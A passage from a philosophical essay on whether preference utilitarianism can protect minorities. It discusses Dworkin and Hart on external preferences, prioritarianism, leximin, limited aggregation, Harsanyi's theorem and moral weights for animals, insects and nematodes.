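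Hart thought Dworkin had therefore shifted to a different argument, that people who lose a liberty because of others' contempt are being treated as inferior. On that argument, the preference is objectionable because of its content, not because it is external. Hart rejected this argument too. A minority that loses a fair count might conclude only that it has too few supporters so far, and a majority that thinks a practice sinful may even act out of concern for the sinners.

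Hart seems to be right that nobody is counted twice, but Dworkin's complaint has some merit. Suppose there is one dose of medicine for two equally ill patients. One patient has 50 friends who want her to have it, and the other has nobody. The friends will never learn what happened, so their grief does not affect the sum. Adding up the preferences still favors giving the medicine to the popular patient. The lonely patient loses because nobody else cares about him, which is hard to reconcile with equal concern.

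In a different argument, Dworkin later claimed that preference utilitarians cannot give weight to a Nazi's wish that Jews' preferences matter less. Utilitarians believe that everyone's preferences matter equally, so counting that wish would mean treating a theory that contradicts their own as if it might be right. But utilitarians can give a preference weight without agreeing with it. Democracies count the votes of citizens who want to abolish democracy, because citizens are entitled to vote whatever their opinions.

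### Losing the kind ones too

A rule against counting any external preferences excludes benevolent ones as well as malicious ones. Suppose ten people in wheelchairs want a ramp, each with strength 10, and 150 taxpayers would rather keep the money, each with strength 1. Another 100 people want the ramp built for the sake of those who need it, also with strength 1 each. The ramp wins 200 to 150 if all these preferences count, but loses 150 to 100 if the external ones are excluded.

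Hart's example was the 1967 reform of England's law on homosexuality, in which the disinterested support of heterosexual liberals may well have been decisive. (Excluding every external preference would have produced the same reform, since it would also have excluded those of the opponents.) Regan (1978), in *Glosses on Dworkin*, goes further, claiming that legislators in a large and varied democracy pass almost every law in response to external preferences, and that these are crucial about half the time. Dworkin had defended minimum-wage laws as unlikely to rest on such preferences, but Regan thinks they plainly do, because many of their supporters earn more than the minimum and want a fairer society.

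Some theorists accept the loss. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues that when we evaluate a society, we should ignore both altruism and malice wherever they do not affect the welfare of the person who has them. This has the merit of treating the two alike, and it would give the lonely patient the same chance as the popular one. But a person in a wheelchair would then get a ramp only if her own preference were strong enough. Removing only hostile preferences would still get her the ramp, but it requires judging preferences by their content, which leads back to Harsanyi's problem.

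### Mixed motives

Few people hate their neighbours for no reason and with nothing to gain. Dworkin discusses a white man who wants to be among white people solely because he is prejudiced against black people. Dworkin treats this preference as external, even though it concerns the man's own company, because it is "parasitic" on the prejudice. By contrast, a white applicant might want a law school to exclude black students because this improves his own chances of a place. On Dworkin's view, this preference is personal and should count, because the exclusion is a means to something the applicant wants for himself.

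Excluding these preferences therefore protects people against contempt but not against greed. If the 510 people in the opening example wanted the minority's houses instead of its suffering, and everyone's preferences were as strong as before, they would again win by 510 to 490, and no preferences would be excluded. Hart makes a similar point about free speech, which may need protection from people who would suppress it for the sake of their own prosperity or security.

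Most real cases will involve mixed motives. If each of the 510 is driven half by contempt and half by wanting a house, removing the contempt leaves 255 against 490, and the minority is safe unless self-interest makes up more than 96 percent of the motive. But with 5,100 people in the majority, self-interest would only have to exceed about 10 percent to outweigh the minority, so the minority's fate would depend on somebody's estimate of the majority's motives.

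It is hard to see how anyone could make that estimate. Harsanyi measured the strength of a preference by the risks people would take to satisfy it. Sen and Williams point out that these measurements come from a person's whole, consistent set of preferences, and that the scale is hard to keep once some of those preferences are removed. A man's choices may show that he would pay $100 to keep a family off his street, but not how much of that is for quiet and how much is for spite.

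Dworkin agreed that nobody can do this sorting in practical politics. He proposed giving people a right to any specific liberty that external preferences are likely to defeat, whatever the mixture of motives. Hart found this paradoxical, because the rights would disappear as a society became more tolerant. They would also be no use against a tyrant who never claimed to be acting on a vote or a sum of preferences.

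### Laundering

Robert Goodin's 1986 essay "Laundering Preferences" gave the practice its name. Goodin distinguishes filters on what goes into a social decision from filters on what comes out. An output filter would forbid harming the minority however much people want to, so we would not need to examine anyone's motives. An input filter, which is what Goodin means by laundering, excludes the wish to harm them from the count.

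He justifies this partly by appealing to people's own preferences. Somebody may wish that he did not hate his neighbours, and if we ignore his hatred we respect what he wants on reflection. People who have to defend their demands in public also tend to drop the ones they would be ashamed to explain, so they do some of the laundering themselves. This is an attractive answer to Sen and Williams, because the standard now comes from the people whose preferences we filter. In the opening example, only 21 of the 510 would need to disown their hatred, since the rest would then lose by 489 to 490.

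The drawback is that the method works only on bigots who are ashamed of their hatred. Where hatred is socially acceptable, hardly anyone will disown it, and public debate may encourage people to exaggerate it.

People may also disown the wrong preferences. Dworkin notes that the majority who would like to censor pornography seems to include many who use it. If we launder their preferences by asking what they want on reflection, we may remove their taste for pornography and keep their wish to ban it for everybody.

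### Hare's fanatic

Hare preferred not to filter out hostile preferences. He treated people's ideals like their other desires, so in principle a Nazi's wish for a world without Jews is included in the sum. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he asked what a Nazi would say if he discovered that his own parents were Jewish. Most Nazis would not want to die, and so could not sincerely prescribe death for everyone of Jewish descent. Hare used the word "fanatic" for the rare person who would still prescribe it, even for himself and his family.

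Hare gave a more exact answer in *Moral Thinking*. A fanatic who fully imagined being each of his victims would take on their preferences, as the teacher does with his students, so his ideal would have to be stronger than all of those preferences combined. Hare accepted that a fanatic with an ideal that strong should get his way, but he did not expect anyone like that to exist.

Hare's confidence seems reasonable for a single fanatic, the case critics like to bring up, but much less so for a large population with a mild dislike. If each of the 49 members of the minority wants to live with strength 1,000, a single fanatic would have to want them dead with a strength of more than 49,000. But 510 people would need a strength of only a little over 96 each, and 100,000 people would need less than one half each.

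He also replied that the Roman crowds who enjoyed watching killings in the arena could have had chariot races or football instead, which would have been just as exciting. Only the extra enjoyment they would get from the cruel option, compared with the best harmless one, should count in its favor. If each of the 510 would enjoy a football match with strength 0.9 instead of 1, the harm is worth only 51 more to them than the match, while the minority's preferences against it total 490. This reply works well for people who want excitement, but not for people who want this particular minority to suffer, since no substitute would satisfy them.

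Hare's approach has the advantage that nobody has to sort motives or decide in advance which ones are wicked. (He added that, in everyday life, we should raise people to detest cruelty and not to calculate about it.) The disadvantage is that he has to side with the 510 when the numbers really are 510 to 490.

### The lion and the buffalo

All these proposals were designed for human beings, and predators are a good test of what they would mean for other animals. Suppose ten hungry lions each have a preference of strength 20 for eating a buffalo, the buffalo has a preference of strength 100 for getting away, and all the animals have the same moral weight. If we count every preference, the lions win by 200 to 100, but if we exclude the lions' preferences, the buffalo wins by 100 to 0.

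Harsanyi's test does not exclude the lions' preference for eating the buffalo, because they have no malice towards it and, as far as anyone knows, do not think of its suffering as something to be glad about. Dworkin would also have to count the preference as personal, because each lion wants the meat for itself. Even a well-fed cat's preference for playing with a mouse probably passes both tests, although the mouse would be no worse off if the cat did it out of hatred.

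We might instead exclude any preference that can be satisfied only by harming somebody else, whatever the motive. That rule excludes the lions' wish to eat the buffalo, but it may also exclude the buffalo's wish to escape, because the lions go hungry if it does. To treat the two wishes differently, we would have to say that the buffalo has a right to its own body that the lions do not have. That may well be true, but we cannot derive such a right from what the animals want.

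Human beings mostly harm animals without any ill will. A farmer who gives his hens no straw wants to save money, and his customers want cheap eggs. Both preferences are personal and neither is malicious, so even the strictest rule against counting hostile and meddling preferences would not help the hens.

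## Can a different way of combining preferences protect minorities?

We could protect a minority from people who wish it no harm by counting everyone's preferences as they are and changing how we combine them.

A single case is enough to compare the alternatives. Each person has a score for how far they get what they prefer overall, and we assume for now that these scores can be compared. In this case, one person would fall from 100 to 0 so that N others could each rise from 100 to 101. The total would change by N − 100, so the sacrifice is better under the plain sum whenever N is more than 100.

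### Extra weight for the worse off

Prioritarians think that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. They still add up scores, but they first put each one through a function that rises more and more slowly. The plain sum is Σ uᵢ, where uᵢ is the score of being *i*. The prioritarian total is Σ f(uᵢ), where f could be the square root. (In the earlier examples about money, the square root converted wealth into satisfaction. Here it applies to the satisfaction itself.)

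The victim's fall from 100 to 0 now lowers the total by √100 − √0 = 10, and each of the others' gains from 100 to 101 raises it by √101 − √100, or about 0.0499. Two hundred of these gains add up to just under 10, and 201 add up to just over 10. A large enough majority can still sacrifice him, but it now needs at least 201 members instead of 101.

A function that flattens out faster raises the threshold much further. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, mention f(u) = 1 − e^(−u) as one possibility. With this function the sacrifice would need about 4 × 10⁴³ beneficiaries, which in practice rules it out. But the same function gives more weight to lifting one person from 0 to 1 than to lifting 13,000 people from 10 to any higher level. Prioritarians can protect the worst off as strongly as they like, but only by giving very little weight to further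 gains for people who are doing moderately well.

Giving extra weight to the worse off also has a surprising effect once we include other species. The philosopher Crummett points out that people normally have a far higher level of well-being than animals, because many more goods are open to them. If we add up the square roots of everyone's well-being, raising a mouse from 4 to 9 counts for as much as raising a human from 100 to 121. The mouse would get priority for almost anything that could benefit either of them equally, even if it was already living about as well as a mouse can. Some animal advocates may welcome this, but having less well-being than a human seems a strange reason to give priority to a mouse that is already contented.

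### Putting the worst off first

Leximin makes this priority absolute. It ranks outcomes by the score of the worst-off being, and if two outcomes tie, by the score of the second worst off, and so on. In our case the lowest score would drop from 100 to 0, so leximin forbids the sacrifice for every N.

Leximin also needs less information than the sum. Greaves and Lederman distinguish comparisons of level (this person is better off than that one) from comparisons of units (this person would gain more than that one would lose), and they note that any formula for social welfare needs at least one. Leximin needs only comparisons of level, so we would have to know whether the hen is worse off than the farmer, but not whether straw matters more to her than its cost matters to him.

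Leximin's drawback is that it gives the worst-off being a veto. Suppose one being has a score of 1, and we can either raise it to 1.01 or raise a billion others from 2 to 100. Leximin requires us to help the one. The unanimity rule that Muñoz discusses gives everyone a veto, while leximin gives one only to the worst off, but under both rules a single individual can block gains for everyone else. If we count all sentient beings, the worst off at any given moment is probably some animal dying in great pain. As long as we could make its death even slightly easier, leximin would require us to do that before anything else.

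### Multiplying the scores

We could also multiply the scores and choose the outcome with the highest product. The mathematician John Nash proposed this rule in 1950 for bargaining problems, where each score measures what a bargainer gains compared with having no deal. The sacrifice changes the product from 100^(N+1) to 0 × 101^N, which is 0 however large N is, so the Nash product forbids it.

This protection depends on the victim's score falling to exactly zero. If it falls to 1 instead, the sacrifice gives the higher product once N reaches 463, and if it falls to 0.01, once N reaches 926. This is because the outcome with the highest product also has the highest sum of logarithms. The Nash product is therefore a prioritarian sum in which f is the logarithm, and the logarithm of a score tends to minus infinity only as the score approaches zero.

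So we need to know where zero is. Bargainers have a natural zero because each knows what happens if they walk away. For a hen, zero could be a life of constant misery, a life barely worth living, or never having hatched, and we can't tell which from how she chooses between straw and a perch.

Counting every sentient being makes the problem worse. If one of them will have a score of zero whatever we do, the product is zero for every option and the rule can't rank them. Negative scores are worse still, because the rule can then favor more misery. Two beings at −10 have a product of 100, and lowering both to −20 raises it to 400.

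The rule does make measurement easier, because doubling all of one being's scores doubles every product and leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged. If we had multiplied scores in the example of the cycling teacher, the dog's moral weight would have cancelled out, so we would not have needed to know it. Those who think a dog should count for less than a person will see this as a defect. They could raise the dog's score to a power smaller than 1, but they would have to choose the power.

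### Claims that are too small to count

Many people who would free Jones, no matter how many people were watching the football, still accept adding up claims in other cases. *On Limited Aggregation* (Tomlin, 2017) begins with two choices. In the first, we can save one person from death or some larger number from paralysis. In the second, we can save one person from death or some larger number from a mild headache. Many people think that enough cases of paralysis would outweigh the death but that no number of headaches would. Limited aggregation is the attempt to keep both judgements.

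The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve turned it into a definite procedure, which he defends in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014). As Tomlin sets it out, everyone with something at stake has a claim to our help, and claims compete if we cannot satisfy them together. A claim is stronger the more its holder would gain from our help and the worse off she would be without it. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with its strongest competitor. We should choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

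Frances Kamm had earlier defended a Principle of Irrelevant Utilities, on which some gains and losses are too small to consider when others have much more at stake. Suppose we can either save one dying person, or save another dying person and also cure a third person's sore throat. If we simply add up the gains, we should choose the second option, because it includes the extra benefit of curing the sore throat. On Kamm's view, a sore throat should not decide which of two people lives.

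We can apply Voorhoeve's procedure to our case by measuring a claim's strength by the number of points at stake, and treating a claim as relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim. The victim's claim has strength 100 and everyone else's has strength 1, so their claims are irrelevant and the sacrifice is wrong for every N. If the others each stood to gain 20 points, their claims would be relevant, and six of them would outweigh his by 120 to 100. This seems close to what Scanlon's supporters want.

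The procedure ranks options inconsistently. Suppose that a claim against death has strength 100, a claim against severe impairment 11, and a claim against mild impairment 2. Severe impairment is then relevant to death, and mild impairment is relevant to severe impairment but not to death. Under this procedure, we should save ten people from severe impairment rather than one from death (110 to 100), and a hundred from mild impairment rather than ten from severe impairment (200 to 110). But we should save one person from death rather than a hundred from mild impairment, because mild impairment isn't relevant to death. These rankings form a cycle like the one Condorcet found in voting.

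If we can save any one of the three groups, the hundred people's mild claims don't count, and we should save the ten with severe impairment. If the dying person isn't among the options, we should save the hundred instead, even though we weren't going to save that person anyway.

Tomlin thinks defenders have a convincing reply to this. We have no reason to expect "ought to be chosen over" to run in a straight line, and even a utilitarian can go round in a circle. Suppose we must give some good to A, B or C, and bystanders would be happiest if A got it and least happy if C did. C, however, would be utterly miserable at losing to A in particular. Taking the candidates in pairs, a utilitarian picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. (She can answer that beating C and so upsetting him is a different option from beating B, but defenders of limited aggregation can redescribe their options in the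 same way.)

The reply is less useful to preference utilitarians, who add up preferences to produce a single ranking of outcomes from best to worst. The philosopher Larry Temkin uses limited aggregation to judge which outcomes are better, and Tomlin says anyone who does this has to deny that "better than" is transitive. They would have to accept that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

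Tomlin's own objection concerns groups whose members have claims of different strengths. In one of his cases, we can save either one dying person (Group A) or ten people with severe impairment (Group B). On our numbers, Group B wins by 110 to 100. Then ten people with mild impairment join each group. If we compare each newcomer's claim with the strongest claim in the other group, the claims added to A are relevant (2 against 11), but those added to B are not (2 against 100). Group A now wins by 120 to 110, even though we added the same claims to both groups.

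If we compare every claim with the strongest one in either group, a group can lose because someone with a stronger claim joins it. Suppose Group A is a hundred people with mild impairment and Group B is again the ten with severe impairment. Group A wins by 200 to 110. If a dying person joins Group A, her claim makes all the mild ones irrelevant, and Group A loses by 100 to 110.

Joe Horton has argued that something like this will happen on any version of the view. According to *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, which disputes his conclusion, he offers defenders two unpleasant possibilities. Either a losing group can overtake a winning group by gaining fewer and weaker claims than the winning group does, or merging two losing groups and merging two winning groups can make the losers win. The second result can arise if equal claims on opposite sides cancel before we ask which of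 the remaining claims are relevant. For example, one dying person beats a hundred people with mild impairments, and ten people with severe impairments beat one dying person. If we combine the two winners into one group and the two losers into another, the two deaths cancel, and the ten severe impairments lose to the hundred mild ones.

Philosophers are still trying to repair the view. Liao and Lim (2024), in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, develop a threshold approach. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, looks for a justification that starts from individuals and lets the numbers matter without counting them directly. Such a justification might explain why headaches should not add up to a death. It is harder to see how it would remove the odd results, because they arise whenever there is a point at which claims stop counting.

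### Limited aggregation for animals

Eggel and Martin, in *Limited aggregation for resolving human-wildlife conflicts*, extend the view to disputes such as those over wolves that kill sheep, or culls meant to stop a disease reaching livestock. *Limited aggregation and zoonotic disease outbreaks* (2022) had already recommended it for outbreaks. Eggel and Martin are responding to principles like James Sterba's, on which humans may attack the basic needs of animals to meet their own basic needs, but not for trivial purposes. They agree with the ban on attacks for trivial purposes. They object to the exception for basic needs because it favours humans no matter how many animals are affected, and because it treats a week of illness and the loss of a limb as the same kind of thing.

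They assume, for the sake of argument, that animals matter less than humans, since wildlife managers would reject anything stronger. Even so, they conclude that we should often give wild animals' interests more weight than we do.

A low moral weight combined with a cut-off can have the same effect as a weight of zero. Suppose a human's claim against death has strength 100, and an animal's has the same strength before we multiply it by a moral weight of 0.05. After weighting, the animal's claim has strength 5. On the plain sum, 21 such animals would outweigh one human life. With a cut-off of one tenth, claims weaker than 10 are irrelevant to the human's claim, so even a million such animals would not outweigh it.

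We could avoid this by testing for relevance before applying the weights. An animal's death would then always be relevant to a human's, and enough animals would outweigh a person, which could matter a great deal given how many insects there are. The rule is meant to stop many small claims from outweighing a large one, but whether it stops animals from outweighing a human depends on which step comes first.

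### Rights that limit the sum

Robert Nozick proposed that rights should work as "side constraints" on what we may do. A preference utilitarian using this idea would rule out every act that violates somebody's rights, then choose the act with the highest total preference satisfaction from the rest. Nozick's constraints would forbid killing one innocent person even to prevent five murders, so following them is different from simply minimising violations of rights.

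Whether rights protect the victim in our case depends on how he loses his 100 points. If we would have to take his organs or his house, a right to them forbids it, whatever N is. But if he falls to 0 because we fail to rescue him, a right against interference does not help. Nozick's constraints would forbid a television station to electrocute a man to entertain its viewers, but they would not require it to turn off the transmitter to rescue Jones, since nobody attacked him and leaving him where he is does not interfere with him further. Tomlin makes the related point that someone can count every headache when deciding whom to save and still deny that we may kill one person to cure the headaches.

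Nozick considered a position he called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", on which only people would have such rights, but he doubted that utilitarianism was a complete moral theory even for animals. If we give animals rights as well, we have to decide what to do about predators. Suppose that lions and buffalo each have a right to life that others must help to secure. The lions will starve unless they eat the buffalo, so we can't respect everyone's rights.

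The philosopher Tom Regan (not the Regan who criticised Dworkin) avoided this conflict by holding that only moral agents can violate rights. A lion is not a moral agent, so it does the buffalo no wrong. This makes the rights consistent, but they then protect the buffalo only from moral agents. A game warden who watches the lions close in violates nobody's rights, and the buffalo suffers just as much as it would if the lions were to blame.

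### A gamble that everyone wants

John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 is the main reason to think that all these departures from the sum are mistakes. It concerns *prospects*, which give various chances of various outcomes, such as an even chance of rain or sun. Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states three assumptions, which apply to a fixed, finite population:

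- The ranking of prospects as better or worse overall obeys expected utility theory.
- So does the ranking of prospects as better or worse for each individual.
- If a prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Economists call this the *ex ante* Pareto principle.

A ranking of prospects obeys expected utility theory if it covers every pair, has no cycles, and satisfies independence and continuity. Independence means that mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two others doesn't change which of them is better. Continuity means that no outcome is so good or bad that chances of it can't be traded off against the rest. We can then give each outcome a number, its utility, so that one prospect is better than another exactly when its average utility, weighted by the probabilities, is higher.

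From these assumptions Harsanyi proved that the overall value of a prospect *p* has the form

V(p) = Σᵢ aᵢ Σₓ p(x) uᵢ(x)

where p(x) is the probability of outcome *x*, uᵢ(x) is its utility for individual *i*, and aᵢ is a positive weight for that individual.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the reason with fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. Suppose we toss a coin. In one arrangement, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the other, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each person has an even chance of getting the fruit they like either way, so by the Pareto principle the two arrangements are equally good. If we set the value of two coconuts at zero, half the value of both people doing well must equal half the value of Ann alone doing well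 plus half the value of Bob alone doing well. The value of both doing well is therefore the sum of the other two values, with no bonus when they do equally well and no penalty when they don't.

The same problem arises in our case. Suppose 151 people each have a score of 100, and we will choose one of them at random to fall to 0 while the other 150 rise to 101. If the scores are utilities, each person's expected score is 150 × 101 ÷ 151, or about 100.3, so all of them want us to go ahead. But every possible result has one victim and 150 beneficiaries, and the square-root rule requires at least 201 beneficiaries to justify that loss, so it rejects a gamble that everyone wants. Leximin, the Nash product and limited aggregation would reject it even if a million people stood to gain and each ran only a one-in-a-million risk, the kind people seem to accept when they drive to the shops.

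(Rights do better here, because people can waive them. If all 151 agree to the gamble, Nozick has no complaint. The buffalo, of course, can't agree to anything.)

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, applies the theorem to CEV, a proposal for an AI that would act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The post argues that if we add a term for equality to such an AI's goals, we risk it making choices that humanity unanimously rejects. One commenter replied that people who dislike a theorem's conclusion are entitled to say which premise they reject.

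Two of the premises are open to serious doubt. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve (2013) attacked the *ex ante* Pareto principle on the grounds that we should decide as we would with full information. We already know that the gamble will leave somebody with nothing. If we also knew who, a prioritarian would refuse to go ahead, and it's not obvious why not knowing should change her mind. But she must then deny all 151 people what each of them reasonably wants.

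The other doubtful premise is that the overall ranking obeys expected utility theory. Suppose two patients need the only dose of a drug. Tossing a coin seems fairer than choosing one of them, but if the two outcomes are equally good, expected utility theory implies that an even chance of each is no better than either. Another commenter on the post imagines two agents, one of which wants to turn the universe into paperclips and the other into staples. If they fight, each has a 30 percent chance of winning. Both agents are better off with an even lottery between paperclips and staples than with a fight, whereas choosing one outcome outright leaves the other agent worse off than fighting would. Anyone who prefers the lottery for that reason has a preference about fairness that Harsanyi's sum of utilities cannot represent.

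### A sum of what?

Even if we accept all three assumptions, it does not follow that we should add up well-being. Harsanyi derives utilities from how we rank gambles, and Amartya Sen objected that they may not measure how well off people are. Suppose the scores in our case measure well-being, and everyone's utility is the square root of their score. Each person would then refuse the gamble unless there were at least 201 beneficiaries, as the prioritarian recommends, and adding up utilities would give the same result. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that the theorem links our attitude to inequality with our attitude to risk. If it is good for people to be neutral about risks to their well-being, we should add up well-being, and if it is good for them to be cautious, we should be prioritarians.

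Greaves thinks Sen's objection is largely about words. In her analogy, we can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which fits through a door, but "twice the size" could mean twice the height or twice the volume. The meaning of "twice as much well-being" may have been just as unsettled before anyone measured well-being by gambles. If so, Harsanyi was free to settle it by using gambles, and utilitarianism is true on that measure.

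For preference utilitarians, the answer depends on what they mean by the strength of a preference. If they measure strength by the risks someone would take to satisfy it, the measure already reflects that person's caution, and taking square roots would count the caution twice. If they measure strength by how intensely someone feels, as Tomasik prefers, they still have to decide whether to add up the intensities or some function of them.

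### The weights that the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that there are weights, but not what they are. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016), who defend a version of Harsanyi's argument, admit they do not show that individuals get equal weights. If we give the victim in our case a weight of 50 and everyone else a weight of 1, the sacrifice makes things better overall only if it has more than 5,000 beneficiaries. If we give him a weight of one half, 51 are enough. Both sets of weights satisfy all of Harsanyi's assumptions. His original version assumed only that two prospects are equally good overall if everyone is indifferent between them, and it even allowed zero or negative weights.

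Harsanyi compared this with probability. A rational person has to act as if she assigned a probability to every hypothesis, even if the evidence doesn't settle one, and somebody who accepts his assumptions likewise has to act as if she had compared different people's satisfactions. The result also seems to hold when people are unsure what they want. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) considers individuals who each have several acceptable utility functions. Given one version of the Pareto principle, for any choice of one function per individual, there must be a social utility function that is essentially a weighted sum of the chosen functions.

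The freedom to choose weights does not guarantee protection for minorities. The LessWrong post suggested using it to limit a "utility monster", an imaginary being that gets far more out of resources than anyone else, by multiplying its utility by a small number. But the assumptions would allow a majority to do the same to any minority whose strong preferences were inconvenient.

To fix the weights for human beings, we can add a principle of impartiality, which says that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that, together with the theorem, this puts everyone on the same utility scale. Applied to a person and a hen, however, the principle amounts to Singer's equal consideration, which Eggel and Martin set aside and the theorem does not support. Browning and Veit (2025), in *Longtermism and Animals*, say that the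 strength of interests, or the total pleasure or suffering a being can experience, may vary by species, which would give animals a different weight in our calculations. They therefore think comparing welfare between species should be a research priority.

*The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species* (2025) lists reasons the differences might be very large, including shorter lives and brains that may limit how intense pleasures and pains can be. If the person in our case falls from 100 to 0 so that N hens each gain one point, the weighted sum allows this when N is at least 101 if a hen's moral weight is 1, and at least 10,001 if it is one hundredth.

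## Would insects or digital minds outweigh humans by sheer number?

There are about 20 quadrillion ants on Earth and 8.2 billion people, or roughly 2.4 million ants for every person. If ants are sentient and an average ant counts for more than about 1/2,400,000 of a person, ants outweigh humanity in total.

Few people think an ant counts for as much as a person, but it is hard to find a principled reason for giving ants so little weight that they don't outweigh people in total. Suppose moral weight depends on the number of synapses, the connections between nerve cells. A person has around 10¹⁴ and an ant has around 10⁸. In artificial neural networks, each doubling of the number of connections tends to bring a similar improvement in ability, which might suggest making moral weight proportional to the logarithm of the number of synapses. A person then gets 14 units and an ant gets 8. Since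 there are about 2.4 million ants per person, ants outweigh people by about 1.4 million to one. Even if weight is proportional to the number of synapses itself, so that an ant gets a millionth of a person's weight, ants still outweigh people by 2.4 to 1.

If we weight preferences by how much food and other resources each being needs, humans outweigh ants. A person needs roughly ten million times as much as an ant, so all the ants together count for about a quarter as much as all the people. But an elephant then counts for more than a person because it eats more, and it is hard to see any reason for choosing this measure except that it gives the answer we wanted.

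### The Rebugnant Conclusion

A world with many more insects and far fewer people could also count as better than the present one. Sebo (2023) reaches this result in *The Rebugnant Conclusion* by extending an argument of Derek Parfit's. Suppose we can create either a million people with a million units of pleasure each, or two million people with 999,999 units each. The larger population seems better, since everyone is almost as happy and there is nearly twice as much pleasure. We can keep doubling the population and taking one unit from each person until we reach an enormous population whose members have one unit each. Parfit called it repugnant to conclude that this last population is the best.

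Sebo compares a small population of people who each have a lot of pleasure with a vast population of ants who each have very little. If the ants have more pleasure in total, a utilitarian who wants to maximise the total should prefer the ant population, other things being equal. Sebo's argument is about pleasure, but it also applies to satisfied preferences if creating a new being with satisfied preferences adds to the total.

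Because ants need so little, this can happen even if humans outweigh all existing ants. If an ant has one five-millionth of a person's weight, all the ants alive today count for about half as much as all the people. But the resources that support one person could support ten million more ants, which would count for as much as two people. If people and ants are equally satisfied for their kind, the total goes up whenever ten million ants replace a person who would have been born. It would go up again if we replaced the ants with something smaller that took even fewer resources to satisfy.

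### Estimates of moral weight

The research organisation Rethink Priorities made the most thorough attempt to work out how much animals count, studying eleven farmed species in 2021 and 2022. It estimated each species' "welfare range", the distance between the best and worst states a member can be in, as a fraction of the human range. If a hen's range is a tenth of a person's, and better housing takes her from half as badly off as she could be to a quarter as badly off, then over a year she gains a fortieth of what a person would gain from living in full health rather than at a neutral level.

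Nobody can measure the intensity of an animal's feelings directly, so the researchers searched the scientific literature for around a hundred traits that might go with it, such as anxiety, parental care and the ability to unlearn a habit. They combined the results in several models and reduced each figure to allow for the chance that the species isn't sentient. Bob Fischer, who led the project, later edited a book with revised figures. The values below are from a commenter's comparison in Grilo (2025), *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants*, where a human's range is 1. The original figures are medians and the revised ones are means.

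| Animal | Original estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.515 | 0.44 |
| Chicken | 0.332 | 0.40 |
| Octopus | 0.213 | 0.27 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0.24 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0.27 |
| Black soldier fly | 0.013 | 0.073 |

The original list also had bees at 0.071 and silkworms at 0.002, the lowest of all. It did not include ants, but if an ant has the same range as a silkworm, ants outweigh humans by about 4,900 to 1. If an ant has the revised range of a black soldier fly, the ratio is about 178,000 to 1. These figures assume that only pleasure and pain matter. Rethink Priorities thinks that rejecting this assumption might reduce the estimates for animals by about two thirds, but not by much more, and ants would still far outweigh humans after such a reduction.

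So the best-known estimates of moral weight make the problem worse, but they are also very uncertain. For every insect on the list, the lower end of the range was zero, and Rethink Priorities described the figures as placeholders. According to the forum post *Do we need a new Moral Weights Project?*, people who write about animal welfare on the Effective Altruism Forum almost always quote these figures, usually with confidence.

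Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, argues that this confidence is misplaced. The model that contributes most to the results mainly counts a species' traits, scoring each as either present or absent. A shrimp and a bonobo both count as "social", although a bonobo's social life is presumably much richer. Many species are also scored as lacking a trait only because nobody has looked for it. Fischer agreed with all of this in his reply. He called the models toy models that nobody should trust on their own, and pointed out that the errors go in both directions, since better research on neglected animals would probably raise some of their scores.

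Fischer also explained that the project tried to avoid any difference between species that it could not justify. That seems sensible for deciding whether to help hens or carp. But whether ants outweigh us depends on whether their weight is nearer to a hundredth or a ten-millionth, and a method that starts by assuming small differences is unlikely to arrive at a weight as small as a ten-millionth. Grilo points out that one of the models used 37 equally important traits, so a sentient creature with just a one-in-eight chance of having one of them gets a range of about 0.003, however simple it is otherwise. That is about 8,000 times the weight at which all ants together would count as much as all humans.

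### Worms in the soil

Nematodes, which are tiny worms, far outnumber ants. Grilo (2025), in *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations*, estimates that the world's soil contains about 4.9 × 10²⁰ of them, or 60 billion for each person. The typical soil nematode has perhaps 240 neurons, compared with 86 billion in a human brain.

Grilo sets an animal's welfare range at

(number of neurons ÷ 86 billion)ᵏ

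and tries different values of *k*. If *k* is 0, every animal has the same range as a person. If it is 1, the range is proportional to the number of neurons. The values in Fischer's book fit a *k* of about 0.19 fairly well, although a report for the same project had found no good reason to think that neuron counts predict capacities relevant to welfare.

To get a total, Grilo multiplies the range by population size and by how good or bad the average life is. He guesses that life is somewhat bad for soil animals, at −0.25 on a scale where 1 is a fully happy life, and puts humans at 0.885. With *k* at 0.19, the combined misery of soil ants, termites, springtails, mites and nematodes is 418 million times as great as the combined welfare of humans. With *k* at 0.5, his best guess at the time, it is still almost a million times as great. On his figures it would be about 70 times as great with *k*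 at 1, equal at about 1.25, and about 1/50,000 as great at 2. In a 2026 reply to Brobin, Grilo said that values from 0 to 2 covered the best guesses he considered reasonable, so it seems we can't say even roughly how much these animals matter compared with us.

We also don't know whether soil animals have good or bad lives. Grilo recommends giving money to a fund that saves human lives, partly because he thinks it would reduce the number of soil animals by expanding farmland. He estimates that each dollar prevents about five billion years of soil-animal life. If those lives are slightly good instead of slightly bad, the same donation does enormous harm. Grilo accepts that he could be wrong and calls for research on whether nematodes have good or bad lives. But his recommendation would reverse if one guess changed from −0.25 to +0.25, so it is a weak basis for deciding what to do with farmland.

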